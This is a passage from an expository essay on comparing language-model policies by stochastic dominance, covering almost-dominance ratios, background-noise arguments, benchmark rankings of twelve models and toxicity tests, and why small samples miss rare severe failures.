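M's curve is zero up to p = 0.05 and then follows 7(p − 0.05). It crosses S's line, 6p, at p = 0.35. Someone who judges the policies by their worst tenth of responses therefore prefers S, but would prefer M if judging by the worst half.

### The factor of 19

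M has the higher expected utility when 0.95u(7) + 0.05u(0) > u(6), which rearranges to

u(6) − u(0) < 19 × [u(7) − u(6)].

M is better exactly when the loss from 6 to 0 matters less than 19 times as much as the gain from 6 to 7. If every point is worth the same, the loss matters 6 times as much, so M is better. For risk-averse people the ratio is 6 or more, which can be below or above 19. Someone whose utility is the square root of the score has a ratio of about 12.5 and chooses M. A hospital where a 0 means a dangerous drug dose might have a ratio in the hundreds, in which case it would choose S.

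More testing can change the threshold. If M turned out to fail 1% of the time, the factor would be 99 instead of 19, and for a failure rate q it is (1 − q)/q. But no amount of testing shows how bad a 0 is compared with the benefit of a 7. Two people can know both distributions exactly and still disagree. (Curves estimated from a small sample can also cross by chance, and more data does help with that.)

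### Reporting what is undominated

An evaluator can report the crossing and discard only the policies that another policy dominates. Here that removes R, which S and M both dominate at second order, and leaves S and M as the undominated set. Readers can then use their own ratio to choose between S and M.

The set of undominated policies may be too large to be useful. In one of Perny and colleagues' examples of dividing rewards between two people, all 512 options were undominated. Whoever picks from the set also has to make the value judgment that the evaluator left out, and may do so without noticing.

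"Incomparable" does not mean "equally good". If S and M were equally good, any improvement to M would make it better than S, but a version of M that fails 4% of the time is still incomparable with S. Suppose a developer replaces M with S because neither dominates the other, and later, for the same reason, replaces S with a version of M that fails 6% of the time. The original M dominates this new policy. Checking each candidate against every earlier version, as with cycles, would prevent this.

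The example also conflicts with a condition that expected utility theory imposes on choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls expansion consistency. If two options are both permissible, adding more options must leave both permissible or neither. When S and the 6% version are the only options, both are permissible, but adding the original M rules out only the 6% version.

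### Making the decision anyway

Someone has to deploy one policy or the other, and a defender of expected utility theory would say that this settles the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists usually justify the theory by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. If such a person deploys M, their ratio is at most 19, even if they never thought about it. On this view, the policies seem incomparable only because the evaluator doesn't yet know the decision-maker's utilities.

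This is a good argument against putting off a decision because the policies are incomparable. But the consistency conditions don't determine the ratio. They allow utility to be any increasing function of how good an outcome is, so one person can satisfy them with a ratio of 10 and another with a ratio of 1,000. A deployer must choose one ratio, but a public benchmark has readers with many different ones.

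A deployer can at least choose openly, by stating a utility function or a risk weight before seeing the results. A risk weight gives extra importance to the outcomes that rank lowest. One way to apply it is to score each policy by the expected value of the worse of two responses. M then scores 6.32 and S scores 6, but with the worst of four responses M scores 5.70, which is below S. Any exact weight will look arbitrary, and a developer could pick one that favours its own model. It is often enough to publish the break-even point and ask which side of it the application falls on. Few people can say whether a dangerous dose is 400 or 500 times as important as a slightly better explanation, but they don't need to if the break-even point is 19, because both figures are well above it.

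In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defends averages by considering a whole series of decisions together, and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a series in which we consistently choose the option with the highest expected value. This is appealing in the case of S and M, because over 100 independent responses S scores 600 in total, while M averages 665 and has only about one chance in 7,000 of scoring below 600. But if the responses go to different people, better answers for 95 of them don't compensate the five who get a 0.

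### Higher orders of dominance

Another response is to require agreement from fewer people. Third-order dominance considers only risk-averse people for whom the value of an extra point falls at a constant or slowing rate as the score rises. To check it, one integrates the CDF twice instead of once and compares the resulting curves. Each higher order adds another integration. Cen and colleagues note that dominance at any order implies dominance at the next.

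Third-order dominance can rank some policies that second-order dominance cannot. Suppose one policy scores 4 a quarter of the time and 6 otherwise, while another scores 7 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise. Both have a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 0.75, and neither dominates at second order. The second policy dominates at third order because its less likely outcome is the better one.

No order of stochastic dominance can rank S and M. M can't dominate because its worst score is lower than S's, and S can't dominate because its mean is lower than M's.

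The extra assumption about how quickly the value of a point declines is also hard to defend for judges' grades. It excludes some reasonable people, such as someone who values every point equally up to a required standard and doesn't care about points above it.

A different approach, almost dominance, ignores violations that are small enough.

### Adding noise to both sides

A higher mean can be enough for first-order dominance when suitable independent noise is added to both options. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z dominates Y + Z at first order. The converse also holds, so noise can never make the option with the lower mean dominate. They also prove that if two options have equal means but different variances, suitable noise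 makes the lower-variance option dominate at second order.

If the same noise is added to S and M, replacing S with M still adds one point 95% of the time and subtracts six points 5% of the time. For any threshold, 95% of the outcomes up to one point below it move above it, and 5% of the outcomes up to six points above it fall below it. If the noise spreads outcomes evenly around the threshold, the upward movement is proportional to 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the downward movement to 0.05 × 6 = 0.30, so M is more likely than S to end up above the threshold. If this is true at every threshold, M dominates.

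The difficulty is at very low thresholds. There outcomes become more common as scores rise, so the six points above the threshold contain many more outcomes than the one point below it. For M to dominate, the noise has to meet three conditions:

- It must be unbounded. Otherwise M's worst possible total is still lower than S's.
- Its lower tail must not thin out too fast. Normally distributed noise fails however large it is, although the failure can be tiny. With a standard deviation of 20, M is worse only at thresholds so low that fewer than one outcome in 100 million falls below them.
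- It must be large enough compared with the difference between the policies.

In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) show how large the noise must be. They measure a gamble's riskiness by the number R that solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1, where X is the gamble's payoff. For the switch from S to M, X is +1 with probability 0.95 and −6 with probability 0.05, which gives R ≈ 3.4. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, its standard deviation must be at least √2 times R, or about 4.8 points. For a coin flip that wins $11 or loses $10, a standard deviation of $156 is enough, which is much less than most people's uncertainty about their wealth.

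These results help people who defend averages, because they don't rely on the usual axioms of expected utility. Someone who prefers more to less and faces enough background noise must choose the option with the higher mean, however risk-averse they are. Pomatto and colleagues also prove that, apart from the choice of unit, the mean is the only summary that both respects first-order dominance and adds up over independent quantities. Tail averages don't add up. The worst 5% of M's responses average 0, but when we add two independent responses from M, the worst 5% of the totals average 6.65.

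### Tarsney's use of background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) uses the same phenomenon to propose a general theory of rational choice, which permits any option that no alternative dominates at first order. The theory seems far too permissive, since it doesn't require us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. Tarsney replies that people who care about the total amount of value in the world are very uncertain how much there is already, for instance because they don't know how many beings live in other galaxies. When we add this uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value usually dominates.

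It seems odd that distant galaxies should affect a decision here, so Tarsney gives a simpler example. Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have 100 more years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of happy years, typically in the thousands. The certain option no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years, and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total.

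Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, but accepts dominance as a backup when expected values fail. One can accept Tarsney's result about background uncertainty without making that replacement. Tarsney notes that the result also applies to people who follow standard expected utility theory, because they already respect first-order dominance.

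### Can an evaluator use this argument?

To use this argument to choose M, an evaluator needs a background quantity that people care about, that adds to the scores, and that is independent of them. A judge's random errors don't qualify. Like random numbers added to the scores, they can make M dominate in the recorded grades without making a dangerous answer any safer.

The scale is a bigger problem, because the theorem favours the option with the higher mean on the scale to which the background is added. Tarsney's background is an amount of value, and judges' grades may not measure value in equal steps. Suppose the drop from 6 to 0 loses 30 units of value and the step from 6 to 7 gains one. Switching from S to M then loses an average of 0.55 units, and enough background uncertainty about value would make S dominate. So the argument can persuade people to be risk-neutral about value, but it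 doesn't settle whether the drop from 6 to 0 matters more or less than 19 times as much as the step from 6 to 7.

A policy's outcomes may also not be independent of the background. For example, the policy may fail most often during a crisis, when other systems are also failing.

Whether to include the background at all is also an open question. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of wealthy bank clients in which 71% rejected a hypothetical coin flip to win $550 or lose $500. They conclude that people who reject such gambles either violate dominance or consider the gamble separately from their other risks. Considering it separately looks like a mistake for an investor. But a regulator responsible for one medical product has good reason to judge that product separately, since uncertainty about the rest of the world doesn't change what the product does to patients.

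The argument is weakest for rare disasters. Tarsney considers a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving lives, against a background with a 95% range of 1,000 lives. If success saves two lives, the gamble has the higher expected value when the chance of success exceeds 25%, and it dominates doing nothing at 25.2%. If success saves 2,000 lives, those thresholds are 0.025% and 0.30%, so dominance requires a chance of success twelve times as high as expected value does.

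The same limit applies to avoiding disasters. Suppose M scored 7 except for one response in a million, which scored −100 million. S would have a much higher mean. But however bad the disaster was, by Tarsney's theorem S could dominate only if the background were so spread out that no one-point interval contained more than about a millionth of its probability.

A developer who cares only about total welfare, and whose scores measure welfare, can reasonably use the argument for common failures, but most evaluators don't meet both conditions.

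### Optimizing without a best policy

Incomparability also creates a problem for training. An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest score, but there may be no policy that dominates all the others. Among S, R and M, for example, neither S nor M dominates the other.

One answer is to fix a reference policy and maximize the mean among policies that dominate it. With R as the reference, both S and M qualify, and the method picks M. Cen and colleagues object that the method can't choose between two qualifying policies with the same mean, even if one dominates the other. For example, policies A and B from the first section both average 6.4, although B dominates A.

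Cen and colleagues look instead for a policy that no other policy dominates. They prove that one exists if the set of available policies is closed and bounded and the curves change continuously with the policy's parameters. To find one, they measure how far policy X is from dominating policy Y by

Ω(X, Y) = max [ F⁽²⁾_X(t) − F⁽²⁾_Y(t) ], with t ranging from a to b,

where F⁽²⁾(t) is the average shortfall below the threshold t. (They give a version for every order.) A negative value means that X has the smaller shortfall at every threshold in the range. The algorithm starts with some policy, looks for one with a negative Ω against it, moves there and repeats. It stops when it can't find an improvement larger than a chosen tolerance.

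The policy the algorithm chooses can depend on the range of thresholds. Suppose it starts at R and always moves to the policy with the lowest Ω. With thresholds from 1 to 10, Ω is −0.20 for S and −0.15 for M, so it moves to S. With thresholds from 3 to 10, the values are −0.40 and −0.45, so it moves to M. In both cases it then stops, because neither S nor M dominates the other. The lower limit in effect determines how much a 0 matters, even if the developer set it for numerical convenience.

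## Almost dominance and its use in ranking language models

M fails to dominate S at first order only because of the worst 5% of its responses. Almost dominance allows such an exception if it is small compared with M's advantage elsewhere. The evaluator calculates the violation ratio, which is the share of the total gap between the two policies that favors S. M almost dominates S if this ratio is no larger than a limit the evaluator chooses. Researchers measure the gap in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two policies.

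### Measuring the gap by area

Almost dominance comes from finance. In *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, Leshno and Levy (2002) compare a guaranteed dollar with a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Neither option dominates the other at first or second order, because someone who values only the first dollar would take the guaranteed one. Leshno and Levy doubted that any real investor has such preferences, and they wanted a rule that disregards them.

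Their rule uses the area between the two CDFs, which is the same as the area between the two quantile functions. Suppose the claim is that Y dominates X. Let V be the area where X is higher, which counts against the claim, and C the area where Y is higher:

V = ∫₀¹ max(Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p), 0) dp and C = ∫₀¹ max(Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p), 0) dp.

The violation ratio is V/(V + C). It is 0 if Y dominates X and 1 if X dominates Y.

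S is 6 points higher than M over the worst 5% of ranks, so V = 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. M is 1 point higher over the other 95%, so C = 0.95. The ratio for the claim that M dominates S is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.95) = 0.24. For the claim that the million-dollar gamble dominates the certain dollar, the ratio is about one in 100 million.

C − V is the difference between the two means, so the ratio is at most one half exactly when Y's mean is at least as high as X's. A limit of one half therefore reduces almost dominance to comparing means, while a limit of zero requires exact first-order dominance.

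Unlike exact first-order dominance, the violation ratio depends on how the scores are scaled. Squaring every score lowers the ratio for M over S from 0.24 to 0.13.

### Whom a limit leaves out

Leshno and Levy proved that Y almost dominates X at the limit ε exactly when Y is at least as good as X for everyone whose most valuable point is worth at most 1/ε − 1 times their least valuable one.

| Limit | Most valuable point, as a multiple of the least valuable |
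|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.08 | 11.5 |
| 0.02 | 49 |
| 0 | Any multiple |

With a ratio of 0.24, M is the better choice for everyone who values no point more than 3.17 times as much as any other. This agrees with the break-even factor of 19 from the previous section, because six lost points, each worth 3.17 times the one point gained, are together worth 19 times as much as that point.

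Suppose the drop from 6 to 0 matters 300 times as much to a hospital as the step from 6 to 7. On average, each of the six lost points then matters 50 times as much as the gained one, so the limit would have to be 1/51 or lower to include the hospital. M would meet that limit only if it failed at most once in 301 responses.

Leshno and Levy acknowledge that the limit is subjective. They suggest finding it by experiment, by showing people two gambles, raising the top prize of one until 95% of them choose it, and calculating the violation ratio at that point. This is reasonable for investors, since very few people are indifferent between a dollar and a billion. But it is not unusual for a hospital to care hundreds of times more about dangerous doses than about slightly better explanations, and the evaluation may be for such a hospital. An evaluator can't dismiss the hospital's preferences as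 extreme just because most chatbot users don't share them.

Leshno and Levy mainly applied almost dominance to the old question of whether long-term investors should prefer stocks to bonds. In their example, stocks return 12% with probability 0.9 and 5% otherwise, while bonds return either 7% or 9%. Their formula gives a violation ratio of about 0.057 for one year, which shrinks towards zero as independent years compound. (The table in their paper starts higher, at 0.095, but shows the same trend.) The ratio also shrinks for a policy's total over many independent responses, but not for any single response.

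### Squaring the gaps

Statisticians had a different reason to relax dominance: no sample can usefully establish the exact version. In *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) recall that, without further assumptions about the distributions, no test designed to establish dominance with a 5% false-positive rate can do better than ignoring the data and declaring dominance at random 5% of the time. This is because any sample that suggests dominance could also have come from a pair of distributions with a tiny violation somewhere.

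An evaluator can test whether the violation is small, however. Del Barrio and colleagues square the gap at each rank before adding it up:

ε₁ = ∫₀¹ max(Q_X − Q_Y, 0)² dp / ∫₀¹ (Q_X − Q_Y)² dp.

The denominator is the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far the outcomes of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. They used this form to work out how the ratio varies from sample to sample, which nobody had done for Leshno and Levy's version.

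The test needs a standard error for the ratio, and evaluators usually get one by bootstrapping. They draw new samples from the observed scores with replacement, recalculate the ratio each time, and see how much it varies. At the 5% level, they declare almost dominance if the observed ratio plus 1.645 standard errors is below the limit.

The amount of data needed depends on how far apart the policies are. Del Barrio and colleagues simulated pairs of normal distributions with a true ratio of 0.01 and tested whether the ratio was below 0.05. When the standard deviations were 1 and 1.5 and the means differed by 0.70, the test succeeded 32% of the time with 100 scores per distribution and 93% of the time with 1,000. When the standard deviations were 1 and 1.1 and the means differed by only 0.14, the test succeeded only 49% of the time even with 5,000 scores per distribution.

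For normal distributions, the squared ratio, like the area form, is below one half whenever the mean is higher, but this isn't true of the squared ratio in general. For M over S, the violation is 0.05 × 6² = 1.8 and the compensation is 0.95 × 1² = 0.95, so the ratio is 1.8/2.75, or 0.65. By this formula, S is closer to dominating M than the reverse, even though M has the higher mean.

### Relaxing the second order

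Leshno and Levy also proposed a second-order rule. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample to their theorem about it and offers a corrected definition. According to Nitsure and colleagues, the corrected definition uses the area between the integrated CDFs.

For grades, the ratio therefore depends on where the scale ends, even though neither policy ever scores above 7. At any threshold above 7, S's average shortfall is 0.65 larger than M's, so each point added to the top of the scale strengthens the evidence for M. The ratio for M over S is 0.81 if the scale ends at 7 and 0.30 if it ends at 10.

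Nitsure and colleagues avoid this by using integrated quantile functions, which always run from p = 0 to p = 1. Their second-order ratio is

ε₂ = ∫₀¹ max(F⁽⁻²⁾_X − F⁽⁻²⁾_Y, 0)² dp / ∫₀¹ (F⁽⁻²⁾_X − F⁽⁻²⁾_Y)² dp.

For M over S, S's curve is higher up to p = 0.35 and contributes 0.0105. M's curve is higher after that and contributes 0.0915, so the ratio is 0.10.

The three formulas therefore give 0.24, 0.65 and 0.10 for the same claim. At a limit of 0.25, M almost dominates S by area and by squared integrated quantiles, but not by squared quantiles. The formulas also respond differently to changes in M's failure rate.

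| M's failure rate | Area | Squared quantiles | Squared integrated quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.057 | 0.27 | 0.0003 |

The second-order ratio is the strictest of the three at a failure rate of 10%, but it falls so fast as failures become rarer that it is the most lenient at 5% and 1%. This is a problem because second-order dominance is supposed to represent caution.

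This is because squaring the quantile gaps gives extra weight to deep failures, while integrating the gaps first dilutes rare failures. A 6-point gap over 5% of responses produces a gap of at most 0.3 in the running total, and M's later gains soon cancel it.

Suppose a policy scores one point more than S except for extremely rare disasters, and let x be the frequency of the disasters multiplied by their depth. The second-order ratio is then approximately x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³). This is below one half when x is below one half, whereas the policy has the higher mean whenever x is below 1. With a limit of one half, the second-order version in effect counts the loss from a rare disaster twice and then compares means. A policy that scored −400,000 once in a million responses would have a ratio of about 0.23 and would pass even a limit of 0.25, although its ratio would be almost exactly 1 if computed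 from squared quantiles.

Which version is stricter also depends on the shape of the distributions. Nitsure and colleagues tried their tests on two normal distributions, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2. The claim that the second distribution dominates the first had a ratio of about 0.2 at first order and 0.45 at second order. They warn against comparing the two ratios because the definitions differ. The limits aren't comparable either, since 0.25 is a different standard in each formula.

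### How relaxation brings cycles back

Almost dominance measured by the squared ratio can form cycles, although exact dominance can't, as the dice from the section on cycles show. Sorted from worst to best, die B's faces are 1, 6 and 8, and die A's are 2, 4 and 9. B is lower than A by 1 at the first and third ranks and higher by 2 at the second, so the claim that B dominates A has a ratio of (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1/3. The claims that C dominates B and that A dominates C have the same ratio. At any limit from 1/3 up, B therefore almost dominates A, A almost dominates C, and C almost dominates B. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one formed by the dice's win rates.

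At second order C dominates both of the other dice exactly, so these dice don't form a cycle there. But other distributions do. Here are three policies with six equally likely scores each, out of 100:

- J: 9, 21, 29, 41, 52, 58
- K: 8, 22, 31, 39, 51, 59
- L: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60

K almost dominates J, L almost dominates K, and J almost dominates L by squared integrated quantiles, each with a ratio of 1/3. All three average 35, and hardly anyone would care which one they got, but an evaluator who accepts ratios up to 0.4 would report three findings that contradict one another.

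The area form of almost dominance is transitive. Its condition V ≤ ε(V + C) can be rearranged as (1 − 2ε)V ≤ ε × (the gain in the mean). Suppose Y almost dominates X, and Z almost dominates Y. At every rank, Z falls below X by at most the amount Z falls below Y plus the amount Y falls below X. The violation for Z over X is therefore at most the sum of the other two violations, while the gains in the mean add up exactly, so Z almost dominates X at the same limit ε. For the dice, the area ratio is exactly one half for every pair, so any limit below one half leaves all three unranked.

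Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, make this point against the squared ratios, which they regard as useful measures of distance from dominance but not as orders on which to base decisions. If everyone in a group prefers Y to X and Z to Y, then everyone in it prefers Z to X, so any order defined by a group's agreement is free of cycles. Because the squared ratios can produce cycles, they can't have a counterpart to Leshno and Levy's theorem. An evaluator who reports that one model almost dominates another by squared quantiles therefore can't say which people would agree.

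### Averaging over rivals

To avoid cycles, Nitsure and colleagues average the violation ratios for the claims that a model dominates each of its rivals, then rank the models from lowest average to highest. They call this relative dominance. Since every model gets a single number, the ranking can't contain a cycle. At first order, the three dice tie with an average of 0.5. At second order, C comes first with an average of 0, and A and B tie at 0.75.

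This method also removes the need to choose a limit, which Nitsure and colleagues count as an advantage when ranking many models. They note, though, that with only two models, relative dominance is equivalent to using a limit of one half. The ranking still depends on whether the formula uses squared quantiles or squared integrated quantiles. With squared quantiles, S has the lowest average ratio of the three example policies (0.22), followed by M (0.33) and R (0.95). With squared integrated quantiles, M has the lowest (0.05), followed by S (0.45) and R (1).

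Relative dominance never contradicts exact dominance. If Y dominates X, then against any third policy, Y's violations are no larger than X's and its advantages are no smaller, so Y's ratio is no higher than X's.

The order of incomparable policies can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a policy T that always scores 6.1 is added to S, M and R. T dominates S outright, which gives S a ratio of 1 against it. M's ratio against T is only 0.71, because M usually scores higher than T. The first-order averages are now 0.48 for S and 0.45 for M, so M overtakes S although neither has changed. Mean win rate has the same weakness, which a developer could exploit by entering several slightly altered versions of a model on a leaderboard.

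### From training runs to language models

Machine learning researchers first used almost dominance to compare training methods. The same method can produce a good or a bad network depending on the random numbers used to start it, so comparing the best run of one method with the best run of another is weak evidence of which method is better. In 2019 Dror, Shlomov and Reichart proposed training each network several times and applying del Barrio and colleagues' test to the resulting scores. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) turned the proposal into a software package, *deep-significance*. They chose almost dominance because exact dominance is too strict to be practical.

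An outcome in these tests is the overall score of a training run, not the score of a single response. *Kompetencer* (2022), which trains models to recognise skills in Danish job advertisements, uses five runs for each model. Five runs are too few to detect rare failures reliably, since a method that fails in one run out of twenty has a 77% chance of not failing in any of the five.

Researchers also use different thresholds. *Kompetencer* counts one model as better when the test value is below 0.5, while *NeuralSolver* (2024) claims dominance only when that value is 0. "Stochastically dominant" may therefore not refer to equally strong evidence in two papers.

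### Twelve models and 5,000 instructions

Nitsure and colleagues were the first to apply almost dominance to language model responses on a large scale. They took 5,000 instructions, each with a reference answer and responses from 12 language models, and scored every response on eight automatic metrics. They combined the metrics by taking the geometric mean of percentiles, then compared the models' distributions of the combined score.

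Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the violation ratio for every pair of models and average each model's ratios over its rivals.
2. Estimate the standard error of the difference between each pair of averages from 1,000 bootstrap samples.
3. Test every pair, dividing the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons so that the whole set of tests is unlikely to produce a false finding. (This is the Bonferroni correction.)
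4. Rank the models by how many of these tests they win, which is a Borda count.

The bootstrap resamples each model's scores separately, although all 12 models answered the same instructions. Resampling whole instructions would keep the correlation between models' scores and probably make the standard errors smaller.

The table shows where some of the models ranked. The last column applies relative second-order dominance to ChatGPT's judgments of the same responses.

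| Model | Mean win rate | First order | Second order | ChatGPT's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Moss | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Flan-T5's fall from sixth place to near last doesn't depend much on the limit. When Nitsure and colleagues used fixed limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 instead of averaging over rivals, Flan-T5 came tenth or twelfth at first order and always twelfth at second order. The other models' ranks hardly changed either.

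The method of combining the metrics mattered more. When Nitsure and colleagues ranked the models on each metric separately and then merged the eight rankings, Flan-T5 was still last at second order but rose to eighth at first order.

Nitsure and colleagues give two definitions of mean win rate. The first, used by HELM, gives the same ranking as the mean when applied to a single combined score. The second is the share of instructions on which a model does at least as well as all its rivals at once. Neither is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins on the same prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how Flan-T5 would have done by an ordinary win rate.

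### How good is the agreement with ChatGPT?

Nitsure and colleagues use ChatGPT's judgments as a proxy for human evaluation. The second-order ranking of the combined metrics had a Kendall correlation of between 0.7 and 0.75 with the ChatGPT ranking. In the published ranks, these two rankings order 9 of the 66 pairs of models differently, while mean win rate and the ChatGPT ranking order 16 differently. Flan-T5 accounts for four of the seven additional differences, so much of mean win rate's lower agreement with the ChatGPT ranking comes from one unusual model.

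The reference ranking isn't neutral, because Nitsure and colleagues ranked ChatGPT's judgments by relative second-order dominance, the method they were evaluating. Mean win rate still does worse when the reference is the first-order ranking of the same judgments. It disagrees with that ranking on 16 pairs of models, while the second-order ranking of the metrics disagrees on 7. But both references use relative dominance, so a simple average of ChatGPT's judgments would have made the comparison fairer.

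The judgments also contain little information about the severity of failures. For each instruction, ChatGPT compared the responses two at a time and judged one better, both equally good or both equally bad. Each win added 2 points to a response's score and each loss subtracted 2. Ties of either kind left the score unchanged. A response that lost to all 11 others scored −22, whether it was slightly clumsy or dangerous.

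The combined metric has a similar limitation because it is built from percentiles and so can't fall below 0, however harmful a response is. The benchmark is therefore a good demonstration that a summary can hide a model's frequent poor responses, but it provides little evidence about rare severe harm. The models are also long obsolete.

Computing time, at least, is no longer a practical obstacle. On the same data, the *deep-significance* package took almost 16 minutes to run its first-order test with 3 bootstrap samples, while Nitsure and colleagues' program ran all its tests with 1,000 bootstrap samples in 18 seconds.

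### The toxicity test

In a second experiment, Nitsure and colleagues compared how often five models produced toxic text. They used about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 nontoxic ones, and sampled 10 completions per prompt, for about 200,000 completions from each model. They scored the text with the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, on six measures, such as insults and threats, and reversed the scores so that higher meant less toxic.

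First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts. When the classifier scored only the completions, MPT-30B came first, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon-40B and Llama 2 70B. On the toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, the two rankings differed by at most a swap of neighbouring models when the researchers ranked the models by their combined score. The rankings could differ more when the researchers ranked the models on each measure and merged the results. For example, on non-toxic prompts, with the classifier scoring prompt and completion together, MPT-30B came first under first-order dominance but fourth under second-order dominance.

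The classifier's input usually affected the rankings more than the choice between first and second order did. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when the classifier was given only the completion and first when it was given the prompt and completion together. MPT-30B went from first to fourth. An evaluator needs to decide whether a mild continuation of a toxic sentence counts as toxic before choosing between first and second order.

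One result is hard to explain. When the classifier was given the prompt and completion together, Falcon-40B came last on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts, but second on the two sets combined. Exact dominance can't produce this reversal, because a model that dominates another on two sets of prompts also dominates it on their union. The reversal appears both with the combined score and when each measure is ranked separately. It must come from the relaxed ratios and the merging of rankings, or from an error in the tables. Either way, evaluators who use relative dominance should check the results for each kind of prompt before trusting the pooled ranking.

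### Later work

Most work since then has tried to compare models on several metrics without first combining them into one score. Rioux and colleagues extended the first-order ratio to several metrics. Müller and Wiesel list this extension among the versions that can lose transitivity when an evaluator applies a fixed limit, and they propose an alternative that stays transitive.

Müller and Wiesel's coefficient is V divided by the sum of V and the gain in the mean. For one metric this equals V/C, so it gives the same information as the area ratio. For M over S it is 0.3/0.95, or 0.32. For several metrics, V is the smallest total violation over all matchings of the two sets of outcomes, and the gain is the sum of the gains on all the metrics. A theorem like Leshno and Levy's shows that, with a coefficient of γ, the better option is at least as good for everyone whose most valuable unit, on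 any metric, is worth no more than 1/γ times their least valuable one.

They also prove that small errors in the data change the coefficient only slightly. If M's scores were off by 0.1 points on average, its coefficient against S could rise from 0.32 to at most 0.42. In contrast, an arbitrarily small change in the data can destroy exact dominance.

Müller and Wiesel tested the coefficient by comparing sunshine in Rome and the German city of Siegen, treating each day as 24 hourly measurements. An earlier method could only show that a coefficient of 0.525 was high enough for 2020, but the new method gave values between 0.11 and 0.16 for every year from 2004 to 2024. Rome is therefore better for anyone whose most valuable unit of sunshine is worth up to about six times their least valuable one.

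Sunshine is measured in the same unit at every hour, but accuracy and toxicity have different units, so evaluators would still have to put their metrics on a common scale before adding up the gains. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) uses tail averages instead to reach the same goal.

An evaluator with a single trusted score can already use the area ratio. A violation ratio of 0.24 for M means little to most readers, but it implies that M is better for anyone who thinks no one-point gain on the scale is worth more than about three times any other. Readers can check that condition against their own priorities.

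## Rare severe harms and the limits of samples

The calculations for M used an exact failure rate, but an evaluator has to estimate that rate from a test. Suppose M scores 0 once in 100,000 responses, or about ten times in a million uses, and 7 otherwise. M still doesn't dominate S at first or second order, because its worst score is lower than S's. But a test of 10,000 responses would contain no zeros about 90% of the time, since 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905. Every score from M would then be a 7, so M would dominate S in the sample, with a violation ratio of zero. Bootstrapping wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only redraws scores already in the sample.

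As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, people use language models so heavily that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

### What a clean test rules out

If a policy fails with probability q on each response and its responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n responses is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n responses without a failure. This approximation is called the "rule of three".

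| Responses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Comparing two policies takes even more data. Suppose one policy fails on average once in 100,000 responses and another fails twice, and an evaluator tests each on 10,000 responses. Neither policy fails in 74% of such tests. When only one fails, the one that fails is the safer policy about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the evaluator would need nearly two million responses from each policy.

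The n in the rule of three counts independent trials. If only certain prompts can trigger the harm, 100 responses to each of 100 prompts are much less informative than single responses to 10,000 prompts. If no harm appears in the 100-prompt test, we can conclude only that at most about 3% of prompts reliably trigger it.

### The few responses behind a tail average

In a test of 1,000 responses, the worst 1% is ten responses. If M fails once in 1,000 responses, its true tail average (CVaR) at 1% is 6.3, because a tenth of the scores in that tail are zeros. The table shows what an evaluator would find, and how the results would change if a failure scored −1,000 instead of 0.

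| Failures in the test | Chance | Tail average if a failure scores 0 | Tail average if a failure scores −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 7 | 7 |
| One | 37% | 6.3 | −93.7 |
| Two | 18% | 5.6 | −194.4 |
| Three or more | 8% | 4.9 or lower | −295.1 or lower |

More than a third of evaluators would conclude that M's worst responses are as good as its typical ones.

Even a perfect estimate of this tail average can hide a rarer harm. If M fails once in 100,000 responses, the failures make up only a thousandth of the worst 1%, so a drop from 7 to 0 lowers the tail average by 0.007. To see the harm in the average, the evaluator would have to average over a much smaller share of responses, which requires a much larger test.

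### Dominance as a hypothesis

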